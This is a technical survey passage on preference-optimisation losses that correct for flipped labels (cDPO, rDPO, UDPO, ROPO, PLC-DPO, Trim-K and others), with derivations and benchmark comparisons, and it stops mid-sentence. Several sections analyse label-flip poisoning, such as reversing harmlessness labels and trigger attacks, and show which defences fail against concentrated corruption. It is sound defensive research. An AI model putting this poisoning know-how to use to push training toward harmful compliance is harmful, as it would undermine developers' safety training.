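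The clearest natural example of concentrated corruption comes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses, had a language model describe each feature, and estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning. Refusing the user's request had the largest effect, lowering the chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other complied, voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

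A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Movva and colleagues then flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest. The releases containing these pairs had about 240,000 votes before filtering. After the flip, the safety score rose to 46.2%, and the model's other scores did not change significantly.

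Visitors probably did prefer the responses they chose, so these votes are wrong only for a developer who wants a model that refuses harmful requests. Relabelling by a second group of similar voters would not have revealed the problem, because they would have agreed with most of the votes. Movva and colleagues found it without a second judge, by listing what the voters rewarded and checking whether a developer would want a model to learn it.

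## How do cDPO and rDPO correct for a known share of wrong labels?

Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) both take the share of wrong labels, ε, as an input. cDPO stops raising a pair's margin once the margin reaches a limit, while rDPO changes the loss so that the effects of random label flips cancel out on average. In tests, rDPO has repaired much of the damage from uniform flips, while cDPO has repaired very little. Neither method can repair a subset of the data in which most labels are wrong.

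cDPO and rDPO both use two losses. For a pair with margin m, the ordinary DPO loss is L = −log σ(m), and the loss with the pair's labels swapped is L′ = −log σ(−m).

### cDPO sets a limit on each margin

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed cDPO in a 2023 note. It mixes the two losses in proportion to the chance that the label is right or wrong:

$$L_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon L'$$

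*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes this as training toward a target probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. The derivative shows where training stops. Since σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m),

$$\frac{dL_{\mathrm{cDPO}}}{dm} = -(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m) - (1-\varepsilon)$$

The cDPO gradient is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, which gives a margin m of log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.2, this is log 4, or about 1.39. Above that value, the gradient changes sign and training lowers the margin. Ordinary DPO has no such limit on a single pair, so a model that memorises a wrong label can keep raising that pair's margin.

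cDPO therefore restrains memorisation, but it doesn't undo the flips. Suppose that 20% of labels are flipped, ε is set to 0.2, and the model gives all similar pairs the same margin. The correct preference then gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the wrong one gets 0.32, just as if 32% of the labels were flipped and the developer had used plain DPO. The shared margin settles at 0.75, whereas plain DPO would have reached 1.39.

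### rDPO makes the flips cancel

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the swapped loss instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.2, this is 1.33L − 0.33L′. To see why it works, take a pair whose correct label gives the loss L. With probability 1 − ε the label survives and the formula applies as written. With probability ε the label is flipped, and L and L′ change places. The average is

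$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,[(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'] + \varepsilon\,[(1-\varepsilon)L' - \varepsilon L]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2]\,L}{1-2\varepsilon} = L$$

The L′ terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, so what remains is the loss on clean labels.

The derivative of the rDPO loss is

$$\frac{dL_{\mathrm{rDPO}}}{dm} = -\left[\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\right]$$

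The first term is DPO's usual weight. The second is a constant, 0.33 at ε = 0.2, so the gradient never vanishes, however large the margin gets. The constant also applies to flipped pairs, so rDPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on those. The method therefore relies on correct pairs outnumbering flipped ones. When training begins, every pair has a weight of 0.83, and the net push is 0.8 × 0.83 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.5, the same as with clean labels.

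That cancellation works only if the model treats similar pairs alike. On a single pair, the rDPO loss has no minimum, because L approaches zero as m grows while −0.33L′ keeps falling. A model that can tell every pair apart could therefore keep lowering its training loss indefinitely by memorising labels, including the wrong ones. rDPO removes the bias from flipped labels but doesn't protect against memorisation, while cDPO provides that protection but leaves the bias in place.

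*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the rDPO loss as (1 − ε)L + εL′, but that is the cDPO loss. The rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε). Implementing the paper's formula would weaken the training signal where rDPO strengthens it, and it's unclear which of the two losses produced the paper's "rDPO" scores.

### The price of the correction

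The correction makes training noisier. L − L′ is always equal to −m, so a flip changes the rDPO loss on a pair by m/(1 − 2ε), and the variance that random flips add is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,m^2$$

This variance is 0.44m² at 20% noise, 6m² at 40% and about 25m² at 45%. At 50%, the formula divides by zero. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded and leaves the solution unchanged. But doing so also shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so the signal is no easier to distinguish from the noise.

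They also proved a guarantee for log-linear models, assuming that labels flip at random at a known rate ε below one half and that the starting model's responses cover the relevant features well. The guarantee bounds how far the trained model's expected reward falls below the best possible, and this bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Flips multiply the bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), so matching the clean-label bound takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, the same multiple as in the information calculation for nearly even pairs. The extra pairs are needed because rDPO can correct the direction of learning but can't restore information that the flips destroyed. For neural networks, the bound on the error in the model's parameters also includes a term that more data doesn't remove.

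Their first experiment suited rDPO well. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, then trained GPT-2 Large on the pairs to continue film reviews in a positive tone. After 1,000 steps, the average reward from a sentiment classifier was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, plain DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO scored 0.83.

"Provably Robust DPO" had no known noise rate for HH-RLHF, so it tested four values of ε and found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the fine-tuned starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. An ε of 0.1 is well below the 25% of labels that other judges dispute in this dataset, perhaps because many of the disputes are over close calls.

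### IPO gives every pair the same target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also stops margins from growing without limit, but it has no setting for the noise rate. It replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Some papers divide this loss by β², which changes its scale but not its solution. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that the loss sets one target margin of ½ for every pair, which strengthens the signal on pairs whose true margin is smaller and weakens it on clear-cut pairs. cDPO with ε = 0.38 would also stop at a margin of ½.

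According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO's squared loss keeps the model's probability ratios from moving too far from the reference model's, while DPO's solution does not. If the chosen response wins every comparison in the data, the margin that minimizes DPO's loss is infinite for any value of β, while the margin that minimizes IPO's loss is ½.

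Flips still shrink the margin that IPO learns. If annotators would agree unanimously without them, the average IPO loss is lowest at a margin of ½(1 − 2ε), which is 0.3 at 20% noise and 0.1 at 40%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest applying the rDPO formula to IPO's loss as well. Doing so raises the best margin on a single pair from ½ to ½/(1 − 2ε), or 0.83 at 20% noise. For IPO, correcting for uniform flips is therefore the same as multiplying β by 1 − 2ε, and the corrected loss still has a minimum.

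Adjusting β cannot fully correct DPO for flipped labels, because flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, lowering β did not restore DPO's clean-label performance when 40% of labels were flipped.

### A loss that discounts surprising labels

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, correct the model's prediction instead of the loss. If the model thinks that the chosen response is better with probability σ(m), and a share ε of labels are flipped, it should expect to see this label with probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). Their loss, unbiased direct preference optimisation (UDPO), is the negative logarithm of that probability, up to a constant:

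$$L_{\mathrm{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had already written down this loss in 2024, but they rejected it as biased because its average over label flips differs from the clean DPO loss. Despite that difference, the average is still lowest at the correct margin, where the model predicts how often the noisy labels favour each response. *When Human Preferences Flip* uses the same loss with a separate ε for each pair.

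UDPO differs from rDPO mainly in how it treats labels that strongly contradict the model's ranking of the two responses. The table gives a pair's weight in each gradient at ε = 0.2. A negative weight lowers the margin.

| Loss | m = −4 (model disputes the label) | m = 0 (start of training) | m = 1.39 | m = 4 (model agrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.18 |
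| rDPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| UDPO | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

DPO, cDPO and rDPO update the model most on the labels to which it assigns the lowest probability, while UDPO barely updates it on those labels. A model trained with UDPO should therefore be less likely to memorise flipped labels, provided it has already learned the right preference from other pairs.

### Tests with 0, 20 and 40% of labels flipped

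Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR summaries. They fine-tuned two base models on the chosen responses, flipped a random share of the labels, and trained with each loss for three epochs. GPT-5 then compared the trained models' responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model on 1,000 test prompts. The figures are win rates in per cent, and the column headings give the share of labels flipped on top of any errors already in the data.

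| Model and loss | HH-RLHF, 0% | 20% | 40% | TL;DR, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
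| cDPO | 72.8 | 70.1 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 60.5 | 51.9 |
| IPO | 71.7 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 82.1 | 78.9 | 67.1 |
| rDPO | 78.8 | 72.9 | 68.1 | 84.3 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
| UDPO | 83.4 | 81.2 | 73.0 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 71.3 |

Plain DPO lost 16 to 19 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. In an earlier study, an instruction-tuned Llama of the same size lost only five points after one epoch. Longer training than in that study may have let the models memorise more wrong labels, but the set-ups also differ in other ways. At 40% flips, rDPO beat DPO by 10 to 21 points, while cDPO beat it by at most about one. We would expect this if cDPO weakens a signal that the flips have already weakened.

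Correcting for noise may not explain all of rDPO's advantage. On TL;DR, rDPO beat DPO by 10 to 14 points before any labels were flipped, and IPO, which makes no correction, beat it by 8 to 14. Natural errors in the dataset could account for some of this. But UltraFeedback seems to contain few label errors, and rDPO still raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 65.4% to 72.1% with no added flips, while IPO reached 72.7%. DPO may simply have been badly tuned. Wang and colleagues tried three values of ε for cDPO and rDPO at every noise level, but they fixed β in advance, so plain DPO had no setting left to tune.

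Small differences in the table mean little, because Llama's win rate with IPO rose by almost four points when 20% of the HH-RLHF labels were flipped, and the wrong labels are unlikely to have caused that gain. So UDPO and rDPO are effectively tied for Llama at 40% flips. UDPO's lead is more convincing for Qwen, particularly at 20%. Three human judges also compared responses to 100 prompts for Qwen at 40% flips on HH-RLHF, and gave UDPO a win rate of 67.6% and DPO 62.6%. GPT-5 gave them 71% and 62% on the same prompts.

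The rDPO correction helped reward models much less. Wang and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 20 responses, and averaged the win rates over both datasets and all three noise levels. For Llama, the average was 75.5% with the ordinary loss, 75.7% with the rDPO correction and 79.4% with the UDPO correction. They also used reward models to train Qwen by reinforcement learning. When the reward model had been trained with the ordinary loss on data with 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen's win rate was 48.5%, so the training did not improve it. With the UDPO correction, the win rate was 56.5%.

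These experiments measured only helpfulness and summary quality. They don't show whether the corrections restore harmlessness or honesty, or how the corrections affect scores on capability benchmarks.

### What happens when ε is wrong?

Developers rarely know the noise rate, so they have to guess it, and the cDPO and rDPO losses respond differently when the guess is wrong. In the earlier example, annotators prefer the better response 90% of the time, which gives a clean margin of 2.20, and 20% of the labels are flipped. The table shows the margin at which the average loss is lowest for several guesses.

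| Assumed noise rate | Margin with cDPO | Margin with rDPO or UDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 0.39 | no limit |

rDPO and UDPO still improve on plain DPO when the estimated share of wrong labels is too low. An estimate ten percentage points too high removes the limit on the margin. In that case, rDPO's gradient stays nearly constant, while UDPO's shrinks as the margin grows.

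Wang and colleagues argue that overestimating the noise is safe with UDPO. Their proof assumes that annotators would all agree if no labels were flipped, in which case an unlimited margin is correct. But annotators are often divided, and then the model still ranks the responses correctly but no longer distinguishes mild preferences from strong ones. Wang and colleagues recommend a rescaled UDPO with a = 0.8, which amounts to assuming that 44% of labels are wrong. At that setting, the best margin is unlimited for any response that wins more than 56% of its comparisons. The rescaled loss still did consistently well in their tests with large values of a, so overconfidence seems to have reduced win rates only slightly.

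Such a high setting can work because UDPO becomes proportional to σ(−m), the model's probability that the label is wrong, as the assumed rate approaches one half. If labels are flipped uniformly at rate ε, the average of this quantity becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−m). The same margin minimizes this average for any ε below one half, so the loss no longer depends on a good estimate of ε.

Experimenters can easily underestimate the noise by counting only the flips they added. If they flip 20% of the labels in a dataset where 25% were already wrong, setting ε to 0.2 in rDPO exactly cancels the added flips but leaves the original 25% of wrong labels uncorrected.

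A developer with no estimate of ε can try several values and compare the resulting models' accuracy on held-out pairs, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did. This works if the errors in the held-out labels are uniform, but if they are concentrated, the comparison can favour the model that has best learned those errors.

A bad estimate of the error rate is less of a problem in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses estimates of two error rates, the share of good answers marked wrong and the share of bad answers marked right. It subtracts one of these rates from each reward and divides the result by one minus their sum. The paper shows that a mistake in the estimates enters its theoretical bound as a scaling factor. It uses the same two rates for all prompts and leaves rates that vary between kinds of prompt to future work.

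### Why one noise rate cannot repair a reversed slice

All the guarantees above assume that the flips are spread evenly, or at least that every kind of pair has more right labels than wrong ones. In the earlier example of a dataset with 100,000 pairs, an error reversed all 5,000 harmlessness labels. The overall noise rate is 5%, so a developer who knows this rate sets ε to 0.05.

At the start of training, rDPO gives every pair a weight of 0.556, compared with 0.5 in DPO. On the harmlessness pairs, this pushes the model toward the harmful response 11% harder than plain DPO. cDPO lowers the starting weight to 0.45 and stops pushing once the margin reaches 2.94, so the model still learns the wrong preference, but more slowly and less completely. UDPO also starts at 0.45, and its weights fall sharply only if training on other pairs has led the model to favor the harmless responses despite the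 reversed labels.

No other ε below one half would help, because the slice has no correct labels to offset the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues extend their proof to noise that varies from pair to pair, but the extended proof requires the assumed rate to be below 50% and at least as high as the worst pair's rate. The proof therefore doesn't cover a reversed slice, where the rate is 100%. The rate was also 100% on the trigger prompts in *PoisonBench*, where rDPO gave little protection.

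Less extreme patterns in the flips also weaken the correction. With random flips, rDPO's relative error in estimating the true preference ranged from 0.22 to 0.67 across the flip rates that Luo and colleagues simulated. The error ranged from 0.30 to 0.84 when flips were more common on pairs with a particular irrelevant feature whose values had a skewed distribution.

*When Human Preferences Flip* points out that cDPO and rDPO apply the same correction to every pair, so they cannot reverse the ones that are probably flipped. Using a separate error rate ε for each slice of the data would fix this. With ε = 1, the rDPO formula becomes (0 × L − L′)/(−1) = L′, which swaps the labels back. The formula is undefined at ε = 0.5, where the labels carry no information. But a developer who knew which slice had a rate of 100% could swap its labels directly, without a special loss.

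## Can training find the wrong labels pair by pair?

Training can find some of the wrong labels, and several methods that act on individual pairs keep win rates almost level as the share of randomly flipped labels rises to 30 or 40%. These methods also treat many correct labels as wrong. Most of them rely on the model having learned the right preference from other pairs, so they can make matters worse when most labels of one kind are wrong.

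### Why a contradicted label is suspect

Suppose training has taught a model that a good answer addresses the user's question. If a pair's label favours an irrelevant answer, its margin will be negative. Either the annotator had an unusual preference or the label is wrong. If a share ε of labels are flipped and the model's own probabilities are right, the chance that this label is one of them is

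$$P(\text{flipped}) = \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)}$$

At ε = 0.2, this chance is 20% for a margin of zero, 50% for a margin of −1.39 and 93% for a margin of −4.

Even a perfect model would often misjudge whether a label was flipped. Luo and colleagues considered a judge who knows the true margin d between two responses and sees one label that has a 50% chance of being flipped. The judge's best guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 50% for equally good responses and 10% when annotators favour one response nine times in ten. Finding every flip among 20,000 pairs would take margins of about 9.9, at which an annotator would pick the worse response only about once in 20,000 comparisons.

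### Giving contradicted pairs less weight

Dr. DPO, the method proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, multiplies each pair's gradient by

$$w = \frac{\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}}{\text{average of } \sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}}$$

where β′ controls how strongly the method favours pairs that the model agrees with. The paper gives an example with two pairs, to whose labels the model assigns probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.37. At β′ = 0.1, their weights are 2.0 and almost zero. At the default of β′ = 1, they would be 1.42 and 0.58. The paper describes this as preparing for the worst case, but the formula actually favours the reweighting of the data that best fits the current model.

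Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, add a term to the DPO loss L. At their default setting, the combined loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = 0.25\,L + 3.48\,\sigma(-m)$$

The term ROPO adds is the model's probability that the label is wrong. As the margin goes from 0 to −4, ROPO's gradient weight falls from 1.00 to 0.31, while DPO's nearly doubles.

The two methods are similar. At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO minimises the negative logarithm of the average σ(m), so over a whole dataset it has the same solution as minimising the average σ(−m). This solution doesn't depend on the rate of uniform flips, as with UDPO at high assumed noise rates. But Liang and colleagues proved that it makes the model certain of whichever response wins most comparisons, whether that response wins 51% or 99% of them. They keep some of the DPO loss partly to reduce this effect.

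Between rounds of training, ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then generates new responses to their prompts and adds pairs in which one of the original responses is labelled better than a new one. This keeps important prompts in the dataset, such as those meant to reduce occupational discrimination.

On TL;DR with Llama-2-7B, 60% of the pairs that ROPO picked out had flipped labels, compared with 34% of those picked out using DPO's loss. Both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so they would rank any one model's pairs in the same order. The advantage must therefore come from training with ROPO's loss, which probably leaves the model with fewer memorised errors. Liang and colleagues instead argue that their loss separates wrong labels better.

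Their results for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback also suggest that the loss matters more than the filter. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate was 82.7%. The new loss raised it to 86.3%, adding the filter raised it to 88.1%, and adding the extra pairs lowered it to 87.7%.

### Estimating a flip probability for each pair

FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses a logistic regression to predict each pair's ε, the probability that its label is flipped, for the UDPO loss. The regression's inputs are the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model and their implicit rewards. Training starts with a warm-up on the regression, then alternates between updating the regression and the language model.

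The gradient changes direction when ε exceeds 0.5. With ε = 0.9 and a margin of zero, FA-DPO pushes the model toward the rejected response with a weight of 0.40, whereas DPO would push it toward the chosen one with a weight of 0.50. This lets FA-DPO correct a group of reversed labels, but only if its features distinguish that group from other pairs.

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each pair its own reliability weight w, which is one minus its flip probability. If the method could set these weights freely, it could dismiss any label as wrong, so it adds a penalty for lowering them. Pairs whose labels match the model's preference, or contradict it only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1. The penalty levels off, so a weight can in principle reach zero, which reverses the label. In the language-model experiments, however, the settings kept every weight above one half, so RW-DPO reduced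 the influence of suspect labels without reversing any.

### One flipped pair in PLC-DPO

PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, considers three explanations for each label: it is right ("clean"), it is flipped, or the two responses are tied. Suppose that a flipped pair has a margin of −0.2, and that recent margins average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. PLC-DPO first standardises the margin:

$$z = \frac{-0.2 - 0.1}{0.2} = -1.5$$

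It then scores the three explanations. With the settings used for the paper's main results, the scores are

$$\text{clean: } a\,e^{z/0.55}, \qquad \text{flipped: } b\,e^{-z/0.55}, \qquad \text{tied: } c\,e^{-|z|/1.15}$$

The paper omits the starting weights a, b and c. With assumed values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the scores are 0.046, 3.06 and 0.027. Dividing each score by the total gives about 1% for clean, 98% for flipped and 1% for tied.

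These percentages determine how much each of three losses counts. The clean loss is ordinary DPO, which would push the margin up with a weight of 0.55 and teach the wrong preference. The flipped loss pushes the margin down with a weight of 0.45, and the tie loss pulls it toward zero. Together, the three losses push it down with a weight of 0.43. PLC-DPO treats the percentages as fixed during this update, so training cannot lower the loss by changing them.

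Finally, PLC-DPO mixes the corrected loss with ordinary DPO according to its confidence. Here the corrected loss gets 83% of the weight and DPO gets 17%, which leaves a net push of 0.26 toward the better response. Training uses only DPO for its first 7%, because the margins carry little information early on, and then phases in the correction.

RW-DPO would adjust the same pair less. If its measure of spread is also 0.2, its settings for language models give the pair a weight of about 0.90. The push toward the wrong response falls only from 0.55 to 0.43.

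PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, so it can treat a label as probably flipped merely because its margin is below average, even if that margin is positive. In the example, it would count a pair with a margin of +0.02 as more likely flipped than clean. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average, so it treats a label as probably flipped only when the margin is negative.

### How many flips do they find?

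Cho and colleagues tested whether flipped pairs get higher flip scores than other pairs. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random flipped pair scores higher than a random unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 20% of labels flipped, AUROC was 0.73 in one test. In another test, which flipped "hard" pairs, it was 0.29, 0.37, 0.49 and 0.59 at flip rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30%. At the lowest rate, PLC-DPO usually gave flipped pairs lower flip scores than unflipped ones. The model may already have ranked the responses in these pairs opposite to the original labels, so flipping the labels made them match the model's ranking.

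PLC-DPO also flagged far too many pairs in the second test. It ranked a flipped label as the leading explanation for 26% of all pairs when 5% had flipped labels, and for 50% when 30% did.

Luo and colleagues measured what share of each method's correction went to flipped pairs in a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. PLC-DPO's share equalled the flip rate at 10, 20 and 30%, which is what correcting pairs at random would achieve. RW-DPO's shares at those flip rates were 26, 43 and 51%. RW-DPO lowered the weights of about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13% of the correct ones, so at most about half of the pairs it flagged were flipped. In a simulation with clear-cut flips, it had found 95% of them and flagged under 1% of the correct labels, but the margins from real language models are much less decisive.

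RW-DPO's corrections were better targeted, but the two methods had almost identical win rates. Both also beat DPO slightly on data with no added flips. Much of their benefit may therefore come from something other than finding wrong labels, such as restraining large updates on difficult pairs. The benefit can't come from mixing in reversed labels evenly, because cDPO does that and had a lower win rate than plain DPO at every flip rate in the same experiment.

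### How much performance do they recover?

The table compares each method with plain DPO in the same experiment. Scores from different rows aren't comparable, because the models, data and opponents differ.

| Method | Model and data | Score | No added flips: DPO / method | Highest flip rate: DPO / method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | preference accuracy | 63.6 / 66.2 | 40%: 55.2 / 58.8 |
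| ROPO | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | win rate | 90.6 / 91.1 | 40%: 82.7 / 87.7 |
| ROPO | Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | win rate | 56.8 / 78.8 | 40%: 35.2 / 79.2 |
| FA-DPO | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | preference accuracy | 68.2 / 73.1 | 40%: 51.9 / 70.8 |
| FA-DPO | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | win rate | 67.0 / 66.9 | 40%: 64.4 / 69.8 |
| PLC-DPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | win rate | 50.0 / 53.8 | 30%: 34.5 / 54.0 |
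| RW-DPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | win rate | 50.0 / 52.8 | 30%: 34.5 / 55.1 |

When the share of flipped labels rises from 0% to 40%, Dr. DPO's preference accuracy falls by 7.4 points, almost as much as DPO's 8.4. Dr. DPO already had most of its lead at 0%, perhaps because it gave less weight to wrong labels in the original data. The paper reports a much larger advantage in win rate, which rose from 56.7% to 61.7% for Dr. DPO and fell from 54.4% to 49.0% for DPO. Flipping labels is unlikely to have improved the model, so the size of that gap is doubtful.

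ROPO led by 22 points on TL;DR before anyone flipped a label. Some of that lead may come from its extra training pairs, which treat the dataset's summaries as better than the model's. The judge then compares the model's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones.

The PLC-DPO and RW-DPO rows come from Luo and colleagues' experiment, the most careful of these comparisons, which used three random seeds and 2,000 test prompts. Both methods won more than 53% of comparisons against clean-label DPO at every flip rate, but only with a reasonably well-trained model. After one epoch, each won only about 39%.

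Cho and colleagues' main result covers 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, none with added label flips. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO averaged 60.5%, but it varied widely by dataset. It averaged 74.3% on HH-Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with better preferred responses, and 60.7% on UltraFeedback. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, it averaged 50.6% and 50.2%, about even with DPO.

The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 judged those comparisons. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO's win rate for one model on the Vicuna benchmark was 61.3%, compared with 76.9% under the reward model.

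When 5, 10, 20 and 30% of labels were randomly flipped, PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on clean labels in 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9% of Vicuna comparisons. ROPO, the next best method, won between 55.0% and 65.0%. The benchmark is small, and plain DPO's win rate on it had a standard deviation of 7.8 points between seeds. In separate tests on Nectar and ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same labels rose from about 50% without flips to 72.3% and 69.5% with 30% flipped. The rise partly reflects DPO getting worse.

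cDPO and rDPO often fail to beat plain DPO when researchers add no flips. In Liang and colleagues' six combinations of model and dataset, rDPO had a lower win rate than DPO in all six and cDPO in five. Both also trailed DPO on win rate in the Dr. DPO paper's main experiment, although rDPO had slightly higher preference accuracy. This contrasts with the UDPO experiments, where rDPO beat DPO on unflipped data. Cho and colleagues' "rDPO" results may not belong in this comparison, because they attribute that baseline to a paper on length bias instead of the one that introduced the noise correction.

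None of these papers reports a separate score for harmlessness, honesty or capability in its main results. Liang et al. and Cho et al. use win rates, and the papers on Dr. DPO, FA-DPO and RW-DPO also use preference accuracy. Some of the HH-RLHF scores may cover prompts about harmful requests, but only as part of an average.

### When most labels of one kind are wrong

If an error flips the labels of 4,000 of the 5,000 harmlessness pairs in the earlier dataset, and the model learns nothing about harmlessness from pairs on other topics, plain DPO trains it to prefer the harmful responses, but only up to a margin of 1.39. At that margin, the gradients from the 1,000 correct pairs cancel those from the 4,000 flipped ones.

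A loss based on σ(−m) removes this balance. Every pair then has a weight of 0.16, so the flipped pairs have a total weight of 640 and the correct ones 160. Training therefore keeps moving the model's probability that the harmful response is better toward 1. ROPO's filter would also tend to drop the correct pairs, because they now have the highest losses, and PLC-DPO would tend to reverse their labels.

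Even a minority of flipped labels can mislead these methods if the wrong labels form a consistent pattern. Luo and colleagues describe a case where the flipped pairs are exactly those on which the intended preference and some other preference disagree, so all the labels fit the other preference. For example, a preference for safe answers and a preference for doing whatever the user asks may disagree only on harmful requests. If the labels on those requests are flipped, the whole dataset favours compliance. DPO then trains the model to comply, and RW-DPO, which starts from DPO's solution, corrects little.

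In their simulations, when label flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the angle between the learned and true preference directions averaged 0.59 radians for DPO, compared with 0.15 for training on the true labels. RW-DPO, the best of the corrections, averaged 0.57. It recovered only about 6% of the directional accuracy that DPO lost to the flips, though it estimated the strength of preferences better.

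FA-DPO did much better against one kind of concentrated corruption. Its test flipped the label of every pair whose simulated flip probability exceeded 0.8, so all labels were wrong within some groups of pairs. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped this way, FA-DPO reached a preference accuracy of 70.8%, compared with 54.1% for ROPO and 47.7% for rDPO. On HH-Golden, FA-DPO reached 98.8% and DPO reached 58.6%.

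The test favoured FA-DPO because a logistic model using features similar to FA-DPO's determined which labels were flipped. None of those features describes a pair's subject. Refusals tend to be short, so FA-DPO might use length to find reversed harmlessness pairs, but this would also flag other short responses.

### Removing influential pairs without judging them

Trim-K, from *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), removes the K pairs whose labels would shift the gradient most if flipped, whether or not those labels look wrong. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Both use the earlier result that flipping a pair's label in a log-linear model shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. Ranking pairs by the size of this shift doesn't depend on what the model has learned or which response the label favours, so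 wrong labels can't distort the ranking.

They tested Trim-K on 160,000 SHP pairs with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the KL divergence from a model trained on clean labels, which is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. When the attack flipped the most influential pairs, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. This was an ideal case for Trim-K, because K matched the number of flipped pairs and Trim-K removed exactly those pairs.

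Trim-K helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular behaviour. With a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the divergence was 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118. When few labels were flipped, Trim-K could do more harm by discarding good data than it prevented.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how much the trained model can change when up to K labels are flipped. Their assumptions hold for log-linear models but not for full language models. The bound limits damage but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Pairs with very different responses have the largest shifts and are often the clearest examples, so Trim-K might discard many correctly labelled pairs that contrast a refusal with a dangerous answer.

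### What clean labels and outside judges add

A small set of trusted labels can show that a majority is wrong, which the noisy labels alone cannot. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* works out how a method could use such a set. It trains the language model on weighted noisy pairs, then adjusts the weights to improve performance on the clean ones. If the better response wins a share p of clean labels and p̃ of noisy ones, labels that favour it should outweigh those that favour the worse response by a factor of

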